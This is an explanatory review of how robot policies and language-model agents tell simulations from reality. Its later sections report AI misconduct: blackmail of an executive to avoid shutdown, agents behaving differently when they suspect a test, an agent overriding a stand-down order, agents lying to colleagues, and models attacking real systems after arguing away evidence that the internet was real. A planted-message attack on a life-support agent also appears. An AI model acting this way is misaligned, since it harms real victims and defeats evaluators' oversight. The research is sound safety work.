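Both worlds in this experiment were simulated, yet the policies still benefited from telling them apart. They learned to recognise which of two sets of demonstrations applied. Nothing in the training connected either set with being artificial, and swapping the labels would have made no difference. A policy trained on simulated and real data learns the same kind of distinction, which happens to match the one between simulation and reality.

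### Borrowing from the other world

Simulated demonstrations can help a policy on a real table even if it learns separate behaviour for each world. Wei and colleagues trained a policy on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, then found the training examples that most resembled each action it took. On the real table, its actions mostly resembled the real demonstrations, and it seemed to fall back on simulated ones in positions that no real demonstration had covered. In the experiments with two simulators, the team estimated from a fitted formula that doubling the demonstrations from the first simulator reduced the policy's error in the second by about 18%, while doubling those from the second reduced it by about 33%.

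*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand switching between the two kinds of behaviour as it picked objects off a moving conveyor belt. After missing an object with an approach like that of its human demonstrators, it accelerated along the belt in the direct manner of its simulated demonstrations and caught it. Another policy, trained on only 10 real demonstrations and 1,500 simulated ones, grasped an object with the two-finger pinch typical of the simulated data and never let go. These are selected runs, which Liu and colleagues present as illustrations of a possible mechanism.

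Wei and colleagues studied only one task, and they put more weight on the trends than on the exact numbers. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found the same pattern in three tasks, which were fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and clearing a mug away. A small classifier identified the domain from the policies' features with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting. In one group of experiments, they used two simulators in which the objects looked similar but differed in mass, friction and size. On two of the three tasks, policies did better when the simulators differed in both physics and appearance than when they differed only in physics, as Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts.

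Complete separation would be no better, because the policy could then learn nothing from the simulated data. Lei and colleagues derive a formula for how much an ideal denoising policy relies on its real demonstrations when it considers an action:

$$\hat w=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{real}}}{\alpha\,p_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{sim}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ measure how closely the current observation and action match the real and simulated examples. Suppose 10% of the training examples are real. If the situation matches both sets equally well, the real examples get a weight of 0.1. If it matches the simulated set a hundredth as well as the real set, the real examples get 0.92, and the simulated ones still contribute a little. If it doesn't match the simulated set at all, the real examples get 1, and the simulated data is useless. The best policies should therefore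 be near the middle case, where real and simulated features are similar enough to share skills but different enough for the policy to adjust them.

### Domain randomisation

Many developers try to make a policy insensitive to the difference instead. In domain randomisation, they list the properties of the simulator that might be wrong, such as textures, lighting, camera position or friction, and give each one a range. The program picks random values from these ranges for each practice run, builds the scene and lets the policy learn in it. After thousands of runs, no particular wood grain predicts the right action, so the policy gains nothing by paying attention to wood grain. If the ranges are wide enough, the real room should be just one more variation. Formally, the policy minimises its average error over the random settings $\xi$:

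$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[L(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

Josh Tobin and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network trained only on crude rendered images with random textures could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

The method is still in wide use. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 real trials to test what each kind of randomisation contributes. Their policy was built on a language model and trained entirely in simulation, on 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives its average success rate on a real two-armed robot over five tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls.

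| Randomised during training | Average real success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying table height and camera position helped most, probably because this changes where objects appear relative to the arm. A policy that always sees the same table from the same place can memorise which movement goes with which part of the image. This memorised mapping fails if the real camera sits a centimetre to one side.

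Jin and colleagues also changed some properties at every time step instead of once per run, so wall patterns and the camera position changed while the arm was moving. This made the simulated world very inconsistent, but it prepared the policy better for the real robot. Average success rose from 15% to 21% when the background changed at every step, and from 21% to 27% when the camera position did. An agent could have found signs of the simulation in every frame, but detecting them would not have helped this policy choose an action.

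### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training needs observations from both simulation and the real world. The system's encoder turns each observation into a list of features, its policy turns those features into an action, and its discriminator predicts from the same features whether the observation was simulated.

1. The program draws a batch of simulated and real examples, and the encoder computes their features.
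2. The discriminator guesses where each example came from and adjusts itself to guess better.
3. The policy predicts the demonstrated actions and adjusts itself to predict them better.
4. The encoder adjusts itself to help the policy and to hinder the discriminator. To do this, it reverses the sign of the correction that would have made the discriminator's job easier.

If $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\mu$ are the adjustable numbers in the encoder, policy and discriminator, the three together solve

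$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\;\max_{\mu}\;\big[L_{\text{policy}}(\phi,\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{disc}}(\phi,\mu)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the encoder cares about fooling the discriminator. If the encoder succeeds completely, the discriminator can only guess. The method therefore tries to erase the very information that Wei and colleagues' probes detected.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced domain-adversarial training in 2015 for recognising images. In one test, a network trained on synthetic pictures of digits read real house numbers with about 87% accuracy. Adversarial training with unlabelled photographs, which taught the network to ignore differences between the two kinds of image, raised this to about 91%. The network lost nothing by ignoring those differences, because a digit has the same meaning in a synthetic picture and in a photograph. A robot, however, may have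 to push harder in simulation than in reality, or the reverse, so its policy may need to tell the two apart.

Another way to align the features is optimal transport, which pairs simulated features with real ones and penalises the total distance between the pairs. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, use a version that accounts for having far more simulated than real examples. They report improvements of up to 30% in real-world success.

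Lei and colleagues compared these methods on their three real tasks. They tried three mixtures of real and simulated data for each task and ran 30 trials of every combination.

| Training method | Success with the best mixture for each task | Success over all mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | – |
| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Co-training with optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
| Co-training with an adversary | 48% | 38% |
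| Co-training with a domain label | 51% | 40% |
| Co-training with an adversary and a label | 70% | 54% |

The middle column overstates performance because it reports the best of three results, chosen after the fact. In both columns, aligning the features or adding a label made little difference alone, but doing both helped a lot. The combined method aligns most of the features and keeps the label as a separate input, so the policy can use what it learned about mugs in both simulation and reality and still adjust its movements to the real table. The last row also includes a step that averages the policy's prediction for the real world with its prediction without a label. Without that step, the figures were 62% and 52%.

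This comparison is not entirely fair to Cheng and colleagues, because Lei and colleagues left out the part of Cheng and colleagues' method that selects which simulated and real recordings to pair. They also tried the reverse of adversarial training, rewarding the encoder for making simulation and reality easier to separate. Average success in simulation fell from 52% to 47%.

These results help to settle an apparent disagreement. *HyperSim* (2026), which presents a system for training robots in simulation, describes co-training as a way to learn features that are the same in simulation and reality, whereas Wei and colleagues emphasise that policies distinguish between the two. Lei and colleagues found both overlap and separation in the same networks. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, the simulated and real ones largely overlapped, but a classifier using all the dimensions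 still separated them almost perfectly.

### Inferring friction, mass and delay

A policy trained with randomised textures and physics can ignore the colour of a floor, but if it ignores how slippery the floor is, it has to walk slowly enough to be safe on ice, even when it is on carpet. Friction, mass and delay rarely show in a single image, so an adaptive policy works them out from what has happened recently.

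Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, trains a four-legged robot's walking policy in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy learns to walk while receiving the true friction, load and motor strength, compressed into a short code. In the second, another network learns to estimate that code from about half a second of joint readings and actions. The real robot has no access to the true values, so it relies on the estimate, which changes as the ground does. The estimate is a rough substitute for the belief over possible states that an ideal agent would keep. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that robotics work often replaces that belief with a compact list of features.

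A policy with memory can also learn to do this without a separate network. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block in simulations with randomised physics. OpenAI did not train the policy to estimate the block's size, but after five seconds of handling, the policy's memory contained enough information to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in about 80% of cases.

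An estimate can change which action is right. In the example of the vibrating robot arm, corrections arrived half a cycle late and made the vibration worse. A policy that has inferred this delay can push in the direction the arm is moving now, so that the push opposes the motion when it takes effect.

Inferring a parameter such as friction means estimating $\Pr(\text{friction}\mid h)$, the probability of each value of friction given the history $h$. This is different from classifying a world as simulated, which means estimating $\Pr(\text{sim}\mid h)$. If a real table and a simulated one both have a friction coefficient of 0.4, an adaptive policy should make the same estimate and the same push on both, even if they are easy to distinguish visually. The label "simulated" is useful when the two worlds differ in a fixed way, as they did in the work of Wei and colleagues, but it doesn't help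 a robot that steps from a dry floor onto a wet one.

A policy like Kumar and colleagues' also cannot indicate that it has left the simulator. Its estimator has learned only from simulated floors, so it matches any real floor to the simulated one that would have produced the most similar readings. If every simulated floor was rigid, a thick carpet might register as a hard floor with unusually weak motors. The robot may still walk well with that estimate. A developer could check for estimates outside the range seen in training, but these would be a sign of unfamiliar ground, which can also occur in a simulator.

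### Whether more realism helps

If a policy can adapt to the differences between simulation and reality, or learn to ignore them, developers may have less reason to make simulators more realistic. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) argued that developers would do better with less realistic physics for navigation. Their policies steered four-legged robots by choosing a walking speed and direction once a second. In the detailed simulation, a controller converted this choice into leg movements, and a physics engine computed the forces 240 times a second. In the simple version, the program moved the robot directly to where that speed and direction would take it, or left it in place if something was in the way.

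They then ran the policies on Spot, a commercial robot dog, in an office lobby that none of the policies had trained in. Policies trained in the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 runs. Those trained in the detailed simulation reached it in 40% of runs if the simulator was Habitat and about 67% if it was iGibson. Policies from the detailed Habitat simulation came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle an average of 41 times per run, compared with 3 times for policies from the simple simulation.

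Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, simple simulation is much faster, so policies trained in it got about ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. Second, policies trained in detailed physics had adapted to details of the simulated legs, much as earlier policies had learned to slide along Habitat's walls. With one robot model, policies trained in Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The real trials don't show how much each reason mattered, because the two kinds of policy never had the same amount of practice.

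Truong and colleagues measured how far Spot's actual speed departed from the commanded speed and added random errors of that size to the simple simulation. This added realism helped: policies trained with it still reached every goal and took more direct routes. The policies commanded a speed, and Spot's own software moved the legs. The team limits its claim to tasks with such high-level actions and expects walking and dexterous handling of objects to need accurate physics.

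Later work on robot arms supports that limit. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with two simulators, the policy trained in worlds with the same physics performed 15.5% better than the one trained with the smallest physical difference tested. Shifting the objects' colours had the least effect. Jin and colleagues also found that realism helped, but better rendering improved real-world success more than better physics did. The benefit of rendering mostly levelled off at a medium setting.

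Differences in tasks and training data may help explain why these two studies disagree about which kind of realism matters more. A block sliding under a rod depends on friction the whole time, whereas a firmly gripped bottle mostly goes where the hand goes. Wei and colleagues expected inaccurate physics to do less harm in tasks with firm grasps. Jin and colleagues' policies trained without any real images, so they could learn how the world looks only from the renderer, while a co-trained policy can learn it from real demonstrations. Jin and colleagues also made the physics worse by setting gravity, friction and bounciness to extreme values, so their results show the effect of badly wrong physics rather than how much a developer would gain by improving a decent simulator.

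Liu and colleagues' conveyor-belt work at the robotics company Industrial Next is the most recent test. When trained on only 100 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 52% of its trials. Adding 1,500 demonstrations from an uncalibrated simulator, with motions from a planner, raised this to only 58%. When the team calibrated the simulator's cameras, masses and controllers to the real set-up and used motions adapted from human ones, success reached 86%. Calibration alone accounted for about 18 percentage points and the human-like motions for about 10. Each policy had only 50 trials, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The calibration improved appearance and physics together, so their effects cannot be separated in this experiment.

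The team also processed the calibrated simulator's images to look more like camera footage, until the simulated and real observations overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of the features. Policies trained on 25 real demonstrations and 75 of these simulated ones succeeded in 17 of 24 trials, compared with 16 for a policy trained on 100 real ones. Wei and colleagues' findings suggest that removing the visual difference should have hurt performance if the physics still differed much. The calibration may have brought the physics close enough, or 24 trials may be too few to reveal the harm. The policies may also still have distinguished simulation from reality, since features that overlap in a plot can remain easy for a probe to separate.

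## How language-model agents recognise simulated software environments

Wei and colleagues' robot policies could tell two worlds apart because they had trained on demonstrations from both. Language models are also trained on text about simulators, benchmarks and software testing, so an agent built on one may recognise a kind of world it has never acted in. One such agent, put in charge of a simulated lunar habitat, worked out from the sensor names which program was running the simulation.

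### Realism in a world of text

A simulated software environment can produce output that looks wrong, or its commands can have the wrong effects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents language models that imitate software's replies, scores an imitated command line on both. File sizes and version numbers should be plausible, the wording and layout should match the real program's, and installing a package should go through believable stages. Results should also be consistent with any earlier commands they depend on. If an agent deletes a file, the file should be missing from the next listing, and a program that needs it should fail.

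Time also has to pass in a simulated environment, so new emails should arrive while the agent works, and later log entries should carry later times. Some operations should occasionally fail, because real servers time out and deny permission. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) instructs the language model that simulates the environment to reproduce the errors and failures that the real system would produce.

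*SchemeArena* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing whether agents scheme, scores realism and internal consistency separately. For realism, a language model rated 200 of the scenarios from 1 to 4 on feasibility (whether the agent could do the task with the tools it has) and plausibility (whether such a situation fits normal practice), and the average was 3.21. Consistency, scored as yes or no, averaged 0.97. These ratings apply to the written scenario, so a scenario rated consistent can still contradict itself once an agent starts using its tools.

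### Scripted tools, copied pages and invented replies

In a scripted environment, programmers write the code that answers each command. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a company's workspace built on the messaging program Slack, where AI agents divide up work on behalf of four employees. The program stores messages, appointments and task assignments, so they don't change by themselves. Its faults tend to occur in cases that nobody thought of. When an agent asked for one day's appointments by giving the same date as start and end, the calendar returned none. In eight runs, this led an agent to believe that its employee was free all day and propose the wrong hour for a meeting. The fault is as repeatable as an error in a physics engine, but real calendar programs have bugs too, so it would be weak evidence of a simulation.

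Copied web pages have different weaknesses. *Memphis* (2026) simulates a job that an agent called Seb had attempted in the real world, which was to get as many lamps as possible delivered with the help of two workers. The search tool finds only the pages that Seb saw and some generated shop pages. A saved page is accurate down to its typing errors, but it doesn't change after it is saved. A link to an unsaved page leads nowhere, and a shop's stock doesn't fall after an order unless a programmer makes it fall. The job covers shifts on a Thursday and a Sunday, but a trial takes 4 to 10 hours, so the simulated clock cannot run at the same speed as a real one.

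A language model can simulate software that nobody has scripted or copied. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, a model called the auditor invents a situation and writes the reply to every command the tested model gives. The auditor can answer any command, but its replies may contradict one another. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tries to prevent such contradictions by giving the simulating model a stored record of the session's state and a memory of everything the agent has already seen.

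In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how convincing Petri's sessions are by showing the tested model a Petri session and a genuine one and asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the Petri session half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it in 14% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Repeatedly revising the auditor's moves raised these figures to between 6% and 26%.

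Many Petri sessions stage rare, high-stakes situations, so the task alone can reveal that they are simulated. To remove that clue, the team took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor invent the rest. Even with the best single method, the re-creations won less than 20% of comparisons with the originals when Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 was the judge. Both the tasks and the auditor's replies therefore contribute to the problem.

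Testers can also take a real conversation and have a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, models then show signs of recognising a test about as rarely as they do in real use. Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because testers must still simulate whatever the tools would have reached.

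### The lunar habitat

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested whether messages planted in an agent's data could persuade it to shut down the life support of a lunar habitat with four people in it. The habitat ran on a modified version of BioSim, a life-support simulator that originated in NASA research. The agent worked up to 24 shifts, four simulated hours apart, and the hostile messages began in the seventh. An agent that thought the crew were simulated might shut off their air for that reason alone, and in early trials agents worked out that they were in a simulation. Habdank read the agents' reports to find the clues that had revealed the simulation, then removed those clues.

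| What agents noticed | What Habdank changed |
|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero on the first shift | The habitat now runs for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrives |
| Sensor times counted up from zero | Readings carry calendar dates |
| Crew members had placeholder names | They have the names of living astronauts |
| Two readings in one shift had the same timestamp | Each use of a tool moves the clock forward slightly |
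| Sensor names and report formats were typical of BioSim | Sensors have realistic equipment names |

Any agent that expects clocks to advance will find a repeated timestamp suspicious, even if it knows nothing about space habitats. The sensor names contained nothing impossible or inconsistent, so only an agent that had learned about BioSim in training could recognise the simulation from them. Another agent found out directly. It read files outside its workspace, found the hostile messages labelled as test material and refused to follow them. Habdank then restricted that agent's access and fixed faults such as crew members briefly vanishing from their compartments.

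Some unrealistic behaviour remained. BioSim gives every crew member a small chance of dying each minute, even in good air. In 19 of 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown, one to three crew members died.

After the corrections, Habdank searched the agents' reports from 672 episodes for "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated". Three reports contained at least one of these words, and none of them claimed that the habitat was simulated. All three were written after the hostile messages had begun. One repeated a claim from the messages, and in the other two the agents refused to act on them.

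Habdank warns that this silence does not show that the agents took the habitat to be real. Some models also return a reasoning trace, which is a record or summary of the text they produce while working out what to do. The same kind of search found many more mentions in these traces, even before the hostile messages arrived.

| Model | Episodes with a reasoning trace | Traces that mention a simulation |
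|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 25 (34%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no traces, so they can't be compared in the same way. The count is also crude, since an agent may use these words when it thinks of the plant as a system to be modelled. But in 52 of the 54 Grok 4.7 episodes, the first mention came in the first shift, while the agent was looking over the habitat. Grok 4.7 writes longer traces than Grok 4.6, but length doesn't explain the difference, because Grok 4.7 mentions a simulation about ten times as often per page.

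### Asking a model whether a session was a test

Researchers can also show a model the transcript of a session and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. They measured success by AUC, as in the tests of video detectors, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for people. On sessions with agents, the highest score by a model was 0.95.

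Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the experiment with newer models and 746 transcripts. The 413 test transcripts included benchmarks that AI companies use for their current models, and the 333 real ones were chats and coding sessions from public sources. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about every transcript. The questions came from a list of 20, and the researchers chose the combination that worked best for each model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test:

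$$P(\text{eval})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". The models reached AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of three companies the newest model beat the older ones. The transcripts differed from those of 2025, so the 0.89 does not show that models have nearly caught up with people.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks transcripts, so a model can score well while calling most real sessions tests. In a separate comparison with two questions, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions. On average, 41% of the answers wrongly called a session a test when Claude Opus 4.5 had been the assistant, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. If a model labels 85% of tests and 50% of real sessions as tests, that label multiplies the odds that a session is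 a test by only 1.7. False alarms also occur outside such experiments. In 2026, for example, agents on the real internet reasoned that they might be in a simulation.

The differences between assistants suggest that the models were partly judging writing style, which has little to do with whether a session is real. Their answers also depended on the question. For two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never agreed that the motive behind a session was to measure a model's performance, but it called the same sessions tests at least 89% of the time when asked about their origin. Both answers can be reasonable, since a well-made test contains a practical task, but the difference makes it hard to say what GPT-5.4 believed.

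### Remarks, answers and activations

In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden in hundreds of pages of essays. It gave the right answer and added that someone might have inserted the sentence to test whether it was paying attention. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* collects later remarks of this kind. Such remarks are good evidence that the idea of a test came up without prompting, although most of Nadeau's examples come from tests that would also look fake to a person.

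The absence of a remark is much weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or may write it in reasoning that researchers cannot see. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) searched the reasoning of 15 models for signs that they regarded a task as a test. For 11 of them, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few remarks, but had only limited access to most of its models' reasoning. Training can also change how often a model comments. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, which could reflect better recognition, a greater readiness to mention it, or both.

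A direct question can reveal recognition that a model would not have mentioned. It also introduces the idea of a test, so the answer shows what the model can work out when prompted, which it may not have considered during the task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and direct comparisons as closer to an upper bound. The upper bound fails if a model answers dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

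Probes don't rely on anything the model says. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built them for six open models using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the resulting activations gives a direction:

$$v=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{user}})-a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\big)$$

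Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer at the end of prompt $x$. The researchers scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along $v$. For every model, the scores from its best layer separated real chat requests from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7.

The same models rarely mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe's scores also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no higher than with random directions.

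A probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and it can detect something other than the idea of a test. For example, chat requests and benchmark questions differ in topic and style, so a probe might separate them by those differences alone. A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Heidari and colleagues changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. Pushing them towards the evaluator side made models talk more often about being tested, raising their score on a scale from 0 to 3 by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, although it hardly predicts what the model says without steering.

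### Stated belief and conduct

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test.

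These figures suggest that Claude Opus 4 behaved better because it believed it was being tested, but they don't prove it. The runs all used the same scenario, and what the model wrote about being in a test varied partly by chance. If the model was already leaning towards refusing, it may have been more likely to write that it was in a test, in which case the statement followed from the decision. Both could also have had a common cause. Dwelling on how conveniently the emails fitted together might have made the model both more suspicious and more hesitant.

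A model's reasoning can be biased towards a conclusion it already favours. In an experiment by Taraz and colleagues, 20 agents admitted in their reasoning that something they were about to tell a colleague was false, then said it anyway. Of these, 18 had first argued away the doubt. An agent could similarly write "this is only a test" to excuse what it was going to do.

Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. Nadeau describes QwQ-32B suspecting a test and refusing to help with racist intimidation, but also Claude Opus 4 noticing that a blackmail scenario was artificial and choosing blackmail anyway. In the lunar habitat, Grok 4.7 received the same hostile messages under different descriptions of their source. It shut down life support in all six episodes when its instructions presented the messages as its own assignment, and in none of the six when they were described as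 coming from a peer. Its reasoning mentioned a simulation in five of the six episodes in each group, so the described source of the messages made the difference. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent reasoned that "the board reads the same either way" and refused without deciding whether the crew were real.

To find out whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, experimenters have to change only that belief. Steering comes closest to doing this, but it can change other things too. In the work of Heidari and colleagues, strong steering made one model return empty answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which steering a model's awareness of tests changed how readily it complied with harmful requests, but Habdank cites a study of open reasoning models in which stated awareness had only a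 limited effect. If an agent recognises a test and acts differently when it does, its results in that test are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

Making a test more realistic usually changes the events as well, so it does not isolate the effect of an agent's belief about whether the situation is real. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their sessions more realistic, three models behaved worse and GPT-5.5 behaved better. In one of the original sessions, GPT-5.5 was monitoring a power station. After learning that someone was going to submit false emissions data within the hour, it overrode an order to stand down and alerted the regulator. The more realistic version had no false submission and no such order, and the manager could be reached. GPT-5.5 raised a single authorised alert and left the other decisions to management. It may have behaved better only because the new session contained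 nothing to provoke the earlier behaviour.

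## When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

In 2026, several of Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during exercises the company believed were sealed off from the internet. Two of the models called the internet a simulation during the attacks.

### Four exercises with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, after searching 141,006 test runs. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a computer on a fictional company's network and find hidden information, called the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up,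 and the machines could reach the open internet.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it | A simulated internet |
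| Internal research model | Broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down | A sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a stranger's system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

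Mythos 5 correctly suspected early on that it was using the real internet. At action 81 of 1,881, it wrote that a check on the repository's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that the internet was simulated. It said it didn't recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took for a staged date.

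Any language model could make this mistake about the date, because training data ends months before a model goes into use. A model that expects the present to match its training data will find the correct date suspicious. The research model also raised the possibility that it was in a "future-dated" replica. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would carry dates from 2025.

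### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by showing separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident, without the preceding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

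The comparison is a little unfair, because the separate instances had to answer a question that Mythos 5 could pass over. But even if Mythos 5 had taken all of that 27% for real without saying so, the total would have been only 28%. A more serious problem is that the separate instances had not read, as Mythos 5 had, that there was no internet. That statement is a good reason to think that something realistic is simulated, so an unbiased reader of the prompt would also have shown some of this gap.

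But the prompt doesn't explain why the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It should have risen, because the prompt stayed the same while signs of a real internet accumulated.

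The research model tried much harder to find out where it was. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model found the internet while looking for it. It then used about 50,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, to test whether this internet was real. A certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the publicly known one, which suggested that it was. But a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a real round trip through its connection.

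During these tests, the model classified 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and did not classify the rest. A separate instance that saw each item alone classified 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed the tests, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was not a chance result. A careful agent in doubt should run tests, but they help only if it interprets the results fairly.

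Anthropic later pointed out to the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question strongly suggested the answer.

### Ten signs against a strong prior

An agent that has good reason to expect a simulation should need strong evidence to change its mind, and we can calculate how strong. Suppose the prompt and the agent's past experience justify odds of 999 to 1 for a simulation. The agent then sees ten independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Multiplying the prior odds by the ten likelihood ratios gives odds for reality of

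$$\frac{1}{999}\times 3^{10}=\frac{59{,}049}{999}\approx 59$$

or 59 to 1. Seven such signs would already make reality about twice as likely as a simulation. An agent can therefore put great trust in its prompt and still find out that the prompt is wrong.

An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will never discover its mistake if it treats every sign of reality as something an elaborate fake would be just as likely to show. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an agent that starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation keeps those odds however many signs it sees. Mythos 5 reasoned this way when it came across several real internet domains and called them "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

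An elaborate fake is still a legitimate hypothesis. A perfect replica would produce all ten signs, and Anthropic notes that builders of such exercises often include realistic details. The conclusion depends on how probable a replica was before the signs appeared. Suppose the prior probability is divided into 1,000 shares, with 1 for the real internet, 900 for ordinary simulations and 99 for perfect replicas. The ten signs nearly rule out ordinary simulations but don't count against replicas, so the odds are still 99 to 1 for a simulation. Now suppose perfect replicas get only a thousandth of a share, because copying the whole internet would be an enormous job, and ordinary simulations get the rest. The same ten signs then give odds of 56 to 1 for reality.

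An agent has to divide its probability between ordinary simulations and perfect replicas of the real world before it looks at the evidence. If it shifts probability to perfect replicas whenever the evidence doesn't fit an ordinary simulation, no observation can ever count against the hypothesis that it is in a simulation.

Mixed evidence is harder to judge. If seven signs each favour reality threefold and three each favour a simulation threefold, the net effect is a factor of $3^4$, or 81, towards reality, and the odds would still be about 12 to 1 for a simulation. Signs can also depend on each other. A builder who copied a website would probably copy everything on it, so ten details from one site may be worth little more than one. A fair reader in the research model's position might therefore have leaned towards a simulation too, though with much less confidence.

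Even a small chance that the target is real can be a good reason to stop. Suppose that chance is 5%, and finishing the exercise has value only if the target is simulated. Continuing makes sense only if the harm to a real victim would be less than 19 times the value of finishing. At action 81, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for its estimate, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had seen no new evidence.

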